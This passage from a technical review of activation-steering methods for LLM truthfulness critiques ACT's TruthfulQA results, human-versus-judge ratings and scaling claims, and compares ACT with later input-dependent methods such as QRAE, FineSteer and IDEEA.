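The other evidence is a chart of True\*Info by category for LLaMA-7B, with and without ACT. Wang and colleagues conclude from it that ACT helps with all types of question, but the chart doesn't include single-vector steering. Li and colleagues made a similar chart for ITI, leaving out categories with fewer than ten questions, and found that one vector per head already helped with most types. Broad improvement therefore isn't evidence that several vectors are fitting different errors. A chart comparing ACT with ITI would be a better test, because it could show whether the extra vectors help most where one vector fails.

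No experiment held out whole categories. Cross-validation splits the questions, so a typical category has examples in both the training and test halves. The 40-question setting comes closest, because 40 questions drawn at random from 817 will probably miss many of the 38 categories. ACT kept most of its gain in that setting, which suggests that its vectors transfer between categories. This result also weakens the case that different categories need different vectors.

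### Human ratings and sample answers

Ten people with at least a master's degree, two for each of five fields (medicine, STEM, law, education and linguistics), rated answers from two models. The table compares the share of answers they rated correct with the automatic judge's True score.

| Model | Judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24.0 | 23.4 (±3.8) |
| LLaMA with ACT | 58.0 | 47.9 (±5.3) |
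| LLaMA 2-Chat | 61.8 | 57.1 (±4.5) |
| LLaMA 2-Chat with ACT | 73.3 | 71.1 (±6.1) |

The human ratings confirm that ACT helps. On LLaMA, the judge's scores matched the human ratings for unsteered answers but were ten points higher for steered ones. ACT increased the share of correct answers by 105% according to the human ratings, compared with 142% according to the judge. Wang and colleagues write that they saw no bias in the judges towards any method, but the judge appears somewhat biased towards ACT on this model. On LLaMA 2-Chat, the gain was slightly larger in the human ratings than in the judge's scores.

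The rating instructions in the 2024 version included a rule to count "I have no comments" as correct. The final version prints longer instructions without that rule but has identical scores, so the raters presumably followed the original rule. They also assessed whether each answer contained useful information, but the paper doesn't include those ratings, which would have been the best check on the fall in Info. It also doesn't specify whether the raters knew which answers came from ACT, whereas Li and colleagues rated ITI's answers blind.

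The sample answers in the appendix come only from LLaMA 2-Chat, and they show why its Info score rose. Without steering, the model often declined to answer harmless questions. When asked which country won the Second World War singlehandedly, it replied "I have no comment", while the steered model said that no country did. The 2024 version has a longer appendix with up to five questions per category, where about forty answers change from "I have no comment" to something more specific.

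Only three change in the opposite direction. One question describes a Jewish American businessman from New York and asks for the surname of this "Bernie". The unsteered model followed the misleading hint and answered Bernie Sanders, while the steered model replied that it had no comment.

Steering corrected some answers but introduced errors in others. The unsteered model recommended defibrillation for a cardiac flatline, which is wrong and dangerous, and the steered model advised against it. But when asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the moon, the unsteered model gave the famous line about one small step, while the steered model claimed that he said nothing there. That answer looks like an overcorrection, since a denial is often right on TruthfulQA, where many questions assume something false. The paper includes no sample answers from LLaMA-7B, the model whose Info score fell most.

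### Other benchmarks and larger models

Wang and colleagues also applied the vectors and settings they had learned on TruthfulQA to two other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.5% on Natural Questions and from 35.0% to 36.9% on MMLU. The steering did no harm on these benchmarks and may have helped slightly, but the gains are less than half of those Li and colleagues reported for ITI. The two papers' unsteered scores differ, so their set-ups can't have been identical. Both benchmarks work by multiple choice, so they don't show whether ACT makes a model's own writing more accurate on ordinary questions. For Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues followed the ITI procedure, which compares the probability of the right answer with that of a plausible false one written by GPT-4.

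Wang and colleagues also say in the abstract that ACT scales to models with 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, but in the body of the paper they concede that steering methods "do not scale effectively beyond 7B". In the full-data setting, larger models increasingly replied "I have no comments". The researchers got better results by adding example questions and answers to the prompt and learning ACT from 40 questions. Each cell below gives the score with these prompts alone, then with ACT added.

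| LLaMA size | True | True\*Info | True and informative, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 43.2 → 54.2 | 39.5 → 46.6 | 35 → 40 |
| 13B | 51.3 → 67.0 | 43.4 → 46.0 | 36 → 36 |
| 33B | 52.0 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 49.6 | 34 → 41 |
| 65B | 58.1 → 72.3 | 48.8 → 50.4 | 42 → 42 |

For the 65B model, True rose by 14 points but True\*Info rose by less than two, and the implied Info score fell from 84% to 70%. If nearly all the uninformative answers counted as true, ACT did not increase the number of true and informative answers at 13B or 65B, and all of the rise in True came from more uninformative answers. The results at 33B are better, so the problem doesn't simply grow with model size. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of this pattern is noise.

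Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They had not fully explored conversations with several turns, where a steered answer becomes part of the text that the model reads next. They also left open whether ACT makes a model less helpful, for instance by making its text less fluent. The paper has no data on fluency, but its scores show that ACT made LLaMA-7B, Vicuna and the larger LLaMA models less likely to answer, and LLaMA 2-Chat more likely.

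## Comparisons by other groups and steering fitted to each input, 2025 to 2026

ACT's lead over ITI was much smaller when another group compared them on a newer model. Liao, Wang and colleagues introduced a method, QRAE, in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (2026). They tested it against ACT and many others on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024. These are some of their TruthfulQA results, in per cent.

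| Method | True | Info | True\*Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69.5 | 89.2 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 67.4 | 98.4 | 66.4 | 41.4 |
| ITI | 79.8 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 41.1 |
| ACT | 79.6 | 91.2 | 72.6 | 42.2 |
| Truth Forest | 82.0 | 89.3 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SADI | 83.1 | 90.5 | 75.2 | 43.1 |
| HPR | 85.1 | 92.2 | 78.5 | 50.1 |
| QRAE | 89.6 | 95.0 | 85.1 | 63.3 |

SADI and HPR are both from 2024. SADI amplifies parts of the model's current activation, and HPR rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them.

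ACT leads ITI by 3.6 points of True\*Info here, compared with 12.4 in its own paper. The two methods produced almost equal shares of true answers, but ACT's answers were more often informative. On the original LLaMA-7B, however, ACT's lead came entirely from a higher share of true answers. The type of model probably explains this difference, since ACT had also made LLaMA 2-Chat more informative.

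The ACT paper tested only the pre-trained version of LLaMA 3, so Liao and colleagues must have run ACT themselves. They don't report their ACT settings or the variation between runs. ITI's True\*Info score had a standard deviation of about five points in its original tests, so the order of ITI, ACT and Truth Forest in this table could easily be due to chance.

QRAE's own lead is too large for that, but its table leaves out a strong competing method from the same group, though the paper cites it. *Token-Aware Editing of Internal Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a True\*Info of 87.8% on the same model, and its scores for the unsteered model and ITI are identical to those in the QRAE paper. It doesn't compare Token-Aware Editing with ACT.

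*Steering When Necessary* lists ACT as a baseline, but the researchers apparently copied its scores for the wrong model. Their table gives ACT an MC1 score of 28.8% and an MC2 score of 45.2% on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, exactly what the ACT paper reports for the original LLaMA-7B. For LLaMA 2-Chat, the ACT paper reports 36.7% and 54.0%. The copied scores make ACT appear to do harm, because unsteered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has an MC1 score of 33.4%. With the right scores, ACT would have the second-best MC1 of the table's baselines, behind ITI at 38.3%.

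### Choosing the vector for each question

ACT adds up the vectors from all its clusters, whatever the question is about. Its successors try to fit the direction to the question.

SADI fits its shift to each input without a stored truth direction. It compares activations from contrasting pairs of texts, such as true and false answers, to find the numbers that differ most. It then scales up those numbers in the current activation and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can only strengthen what the activation already contains. In *Steering When Necessary*, SADI and ITI had almost the same True\*Info on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (76.6% and 76.1%), but SADI's answers were less often true (77.7% against 94.5%) and more often informative (98.5% against 80.6%).

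QRAE first changes which heads it steers. For each training question and each head, Liao and colleagues measure how far apart the activations for true and false answers lie:

$$s = \frac{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert^2}{\sigma^+ + \sigma^-}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations for the true and false answers, and $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are their variances. A small network learns to predict this score from the head's activation. For a new question, QRAE picks the 48 heads with the highest predicted scores. The score also sets each head's steering strength.

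A second network takes the ordinary difference-of-means vector and the question's activation, and outputs an adjusted vector. Liao and colleagues train it first to make the steered model prefer true answers to false ones, and then to make it prefer the best true answer to the other true ones. Choosing heads for each question raised True\*Info from 62.0% to 74.2%, adjusting the vector alone raised it to 83.3%, and doing both raised it to 85.1%.

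This training also helps explain QRAE's high MC1 score. QRAE's second network is trained on half of TruthfulQA to make the model rank true answers above false ones, which is almost exactly what MC1 tests, whereas ACT's probes only learn to classify activations. QRAE is still a lightweight method, but it needs much more training than ACT. Liao and colleagues measured faster answer generation with QRAE than with ACT. That probably reflects how they implemented ACT, which added only 2% to the running time in the original ACT paper's test.

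A side experiment in the QRAE paper casts some doubt on the value of careful head selection. With one vector for all questions, steering randomly chosen heads gave a True\*Info of 65.8%, while steering the heads ITI selects gave 69.0%. Random heads achieved more than half of ITI's gain over the unsteered model.

FineSteer is closer to ACT. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, also take true-minus-false difference vectors and group them with K-means, but they use the cluster centres themselves as steering vectors and blend them for each question:

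$$v = \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Each $c_j$ is a cluster centre, and a small trained network sets the weights $w_j$ from the question's activation. A second network adds a correction. The weights sum to one, so adding clusters doesn't automatically increase the steering strength, whereas in ACT it can.

FineSteer therefore gives a cleaner test of whether several vectors help. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, the True score was 48.4% without steering, 50.9% with one global vector and 54.3% with the full method. Fitting the vector to the question added 3.4 points, far less than the 25 points that several vectors added to True in ACT's ablation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full method raised True from 45.5% to 62.4%. Weng and colleagues give no Info scores, so evasive answers could explain some of these gains, but the answers also became more similar to the true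 reference answers.

### IDEEA and its 9.9% gain

IDEEA, which Wang, Li and colleagues published in 2026, clusters the true and false activations separately instead of clustering their differences. For each selected head, it pairs every false cluster with a different true cluster and takes the vector from the false centre to the true one. With three clusters of each kind, there are six possible pairings, and IDEEA keeps the one whose three vectors point in the most similar directions.

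During generation, IDEEA uses one of these arrows at a time. One version uses the arrow attached to the cluster centre nearest the current activation. The other, called min-perp, picks the arrow with the smallest component at right angles to the activation, to preserve the activation's original meaning. This rule could also pick an arrow pointing directly against the activation. As in ITI, the strength depends on a fixed number and the spread of the head's activations.

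The researchers tested six chat models with two to nine billion parameters. They report an average relative gain of 9.9% in True\*Info over the best method that treats all inputs alike. The published scores match this figure only if we count the better of IDEEA's two versions for each model and leave out SEA, a 2024 method that applies the same projections to every input and beat IDEEA on two of the six models. With SEA included, the average gain is about 5%.

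The average gains over the unsteered models also depend heavily on one model, Gemma 2 2B. Min-perp's average gain is 34.2%, about twice SEA's 17.4%, but its score on this small Google model more than doubled from a very low start. Without that model, the averages are about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. IDEEA's results still support fitting the direction to the input, because min-perp clearly beat ITI on four models and lost by only one or two points on the others. ACT was not among the baselines, so the results are not direct evidence about it.

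In the ablations, letting each activation combine its nearest true centre with its nearest false centre, instead of using fixed pairs, lowered the score by an average of 3.3 points compared with the nearest-cluster version. Using a standard measure of cluster quality to set the number of clusters for each head lowered it by another 4.1 points. This last result is some evidence against the idea that clusters correspond to real kinds of truth or error, because if they did, the most distinct clusters should work best.

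IDEEA also reduced evasive answers. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, refusals fell from 36.5% of answers without steering to 8.1% with min-perp. The paper says ITI increased refusals on this model, but its table shows they fell to 30.6%. Uninformative answers did rise with ITI, from 37.0% to 45.1%, so most of the additional ones were not refusals.

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that process images and text. The method stores one truthfulness vector per cluster of questions and retrieves the one whose questions are closest in meaning to the new question. This approach comes closest to what readers might expect from ACT's description of "customized interventions".

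### Variable strength after ACT

Varying the steering strength added only about two points in ACT's ablation, but it helped more in Token-Aware Editing. Wang, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to predict, from the current activation, whether the next token will be one found only in the false answer. They combine its output with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and steer harder when either is high. Adding this to their improved steering direction raised True\*Info from 83.2% to 87.8%. The classifier alone accounted for 3.6 points of that gain, and uncertainty alone for 0.9.

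The effect is probably larger partly because this classifier learns from tokens in the middle of answers, where the method will use it, while ACT's probes learn from the ends of answers. The same mismatch affects the steering direction. In Token-Aware Editing's tests, a direction learned from the last token gave 69.0%, one from a randomly chosen token 72.6%, and one from the average over the answer 76.7%. This agrees with Truth Forest's finding that sampling activations from unfinished answers helps.

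*Steering When Necessary* reports a less favourable result. Its method, FASB, steers only when the average probe output indicates a problem during generation. The last ten tokens are then deleted and generated again with steering. Replacing the variable strength with a constant one raised True\*Info from 80.6% to 82.1% but lowered MC1 from 48.7% to 43.0%. Removing the deletion step had a much larger effect, reducing True\*Info to 62.1%, below the unsteered model's 66.5%. Steering only after an error appears seems to be too late, because the model then continues from its own mistake. ACT has no deletion step, but it can steer from the first token.

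Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, deal with another weakness of ACT, which pushes an activation without aiming at a particular end point. They set a target for how far each activation should lie along the truth direction, and make the strength proportional to the remaining distance:

$$u = (\beta^* - v \cdot z)\,Kv$$

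Here *z* is the current activation, *v* is a direction of length one, and $\beta^*$ is the target. The matrix *K* adjusts the push for its expected effect on later layers. An activation that has already reached the target gets no push, and one beyond it gets a push back, which ACT can't give because its weights can't be negative. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) learns the strength from data.

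All these methods need a reliable signal of when to steer, and a probe may not be the best one. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens it generates. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better than probes did in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. For Qwen2.5-7B, confidence scored 0.75 and the probe 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

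### One truth direction or many

Whether several vectors are useful depends partly on whether a model represents truth along one direction or many. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven datasets and found that the probes' directions mostly had little in common. A probe from one dataset did poorly on the others, and so did mixtures of probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, found that probes generalised well from simple statements to other forms, including question answering. The two findings may be compatible, because Poulis and colleagues found that generalisation weakens as tasks get harder. A direction could therefore work across simple factual statements but fail on tasks that need more steps.

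If a model has many truth directions, that would support ACT's use of several vectors, but it would also make those vectors less useful on unfamiliar questions. All of ACT's clusters come from TruthfulQA, so they can capture only differences within that benchmark. If a new task has its own truth direction, the stored vectors may not match it, either individually or as a weighted sum.

The steering results fit this worry. ACT gained about two points each on Natural Questions and MMLU. QRAE trained on TruthfulQA raised MC1 by 24.2 points there, but by only 5.2 on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA. Token-Aware Editing gained 25.8 points of True\*Info on TruthfulQA, and 7.0 and 1.9 points on two other benchmarks. Each method still improved results on the other benchmarks, which would be surprising if the directions were completely unrelated.

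Even if truth has many directions overall, one may be enough for a single benchmark. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that adds one direction at one layer. With full tuning, it beat every other steering method in all 12 test settings, and it beat prompting on TruthfulQA with all three models. Linear-AcT, a version of Apple's Activation Transport and unrelated to ACT, was among the methods that came closest. Finding one direction more accurately may therefore improve results as much as adding more directions.

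### Fixed steering on newer models

Results for ITI on newer models are inconsistent, even when different groups test the same model. The scores below are in per cent.

| Model | Tested by | Measure | No steering | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Liao and colleagues | True\*Info | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wang, Li and colleagues | True\*Info | 68.9 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Weng and colleagues | True | 45.5 | 50.4 |
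| Qwen2.5 7B | Wang, Li and colleagues | True\*Info | 70.6 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Weng and colleagues | True | 48.4 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skifstad and colleagues | True\*Info | 48.6 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wang, Li and colleagues | True\*Info | 27.9 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Wang, Li and colleagues | True\*Info | 58.5 | 77.0 |

ITI usually helps, but on each of the first three models at least one group found no benefit. The two starting scores for Gemma 2 2B differ by more than 20 points, so the groups must have used different set-ups. A low starting score also leaves more room for improvement.

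Newer models also score higher than older ones without any steering. *REAL* (2025) gives MC1 scores of 25.5% for the original LLaMA-7B and 40.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ACT raised LLaMA-7B only to 28.8%, so switching to a newer model of similar size brought a much larger gain.

How well steering works may also depend on the kind of error. Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers on TriviaQA, where models often lack the fact, by pushing activations along a truth direction. They tested six steering strengths on seven models of up to seven billion parameters and corrected no answers. But they steered only once, at one layer, just before the answer began, whereas ITI and ACT steer dozens of heads at every token. The lack of corrections also suggests that the push barely changed the text, since a large disturbance should produce a few right answers by luck.

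### TruthfulQA as a measuring instrument

Many of the disagreements come from how researchers use TruthfulQA. Four papers report these scores for the same model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, without any steering.

| Paper | Judge | True | Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Fine-tuned davinci-002 | 61.8 | 79 (implied) |
| *Steering When Necessary* | Fine-tuned LLaMA 2 | 66.8 | 99.5 |
| IDEEA | Same LLaMA 2 judges | 93.7 | 63.0 |
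| *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 56.4 | 25.6 |

The second and third papers used the same judges, so their 27-point difference in True must come from the answers. The most likely cause is the prompt, which can greatly affect how often a model replies "I have no comment". GPT-5.1 did not see the reference answers and rated each answer between 0 and 1, so its figures are average ratings rather than shares of answers.

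ITI's effect on this model varies just as much. ITI raised True\*Info by 9.6 points in *Steering When Necessary* and lowered it by 5.8 in the IDEEA paper, while the GPT-5.1 ratings rose by 1.2 points for truth and 2.3 for informativeness. Rankings of steering methods are therefore meaningful only within one paper, and even there they may depend on the prompt.

The papers also calculate True\*Info differently. The QRAE table multiplies the overall True and Info scores. IDEEA's figures are lower than that product, which suggests they are the share of answers that are both true and informative. For unsteered Gemma 2 2B, IDEEA's figure is 27.9%, while the product would be 34.7%.

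The Info score also penalizes some expected answers. Liao and colleagues point out that "I have no comment" is the expected answer to 56 of the 817 questions. A model that always gave the expected answer would so score only about 93% on Info, while one that always offered something informative would score higher despite departing from the reference answers. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training.

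Some steering papers, including *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), now use the 2025 version of TruthfulQA, which gives two options per question. This format avoids the problems with judges and evasive answers, but it doesn't test the answers a model writes itself.

None of these comparisons includes a frontier model. The largest model in the QRAE and Token-Aware Editing tests has 13 billion parameters, and Weng and colleagues list much larger models as an open question for FineSteer. Only the developers of closed models can run such tests on them, because steering requires access to the activations.
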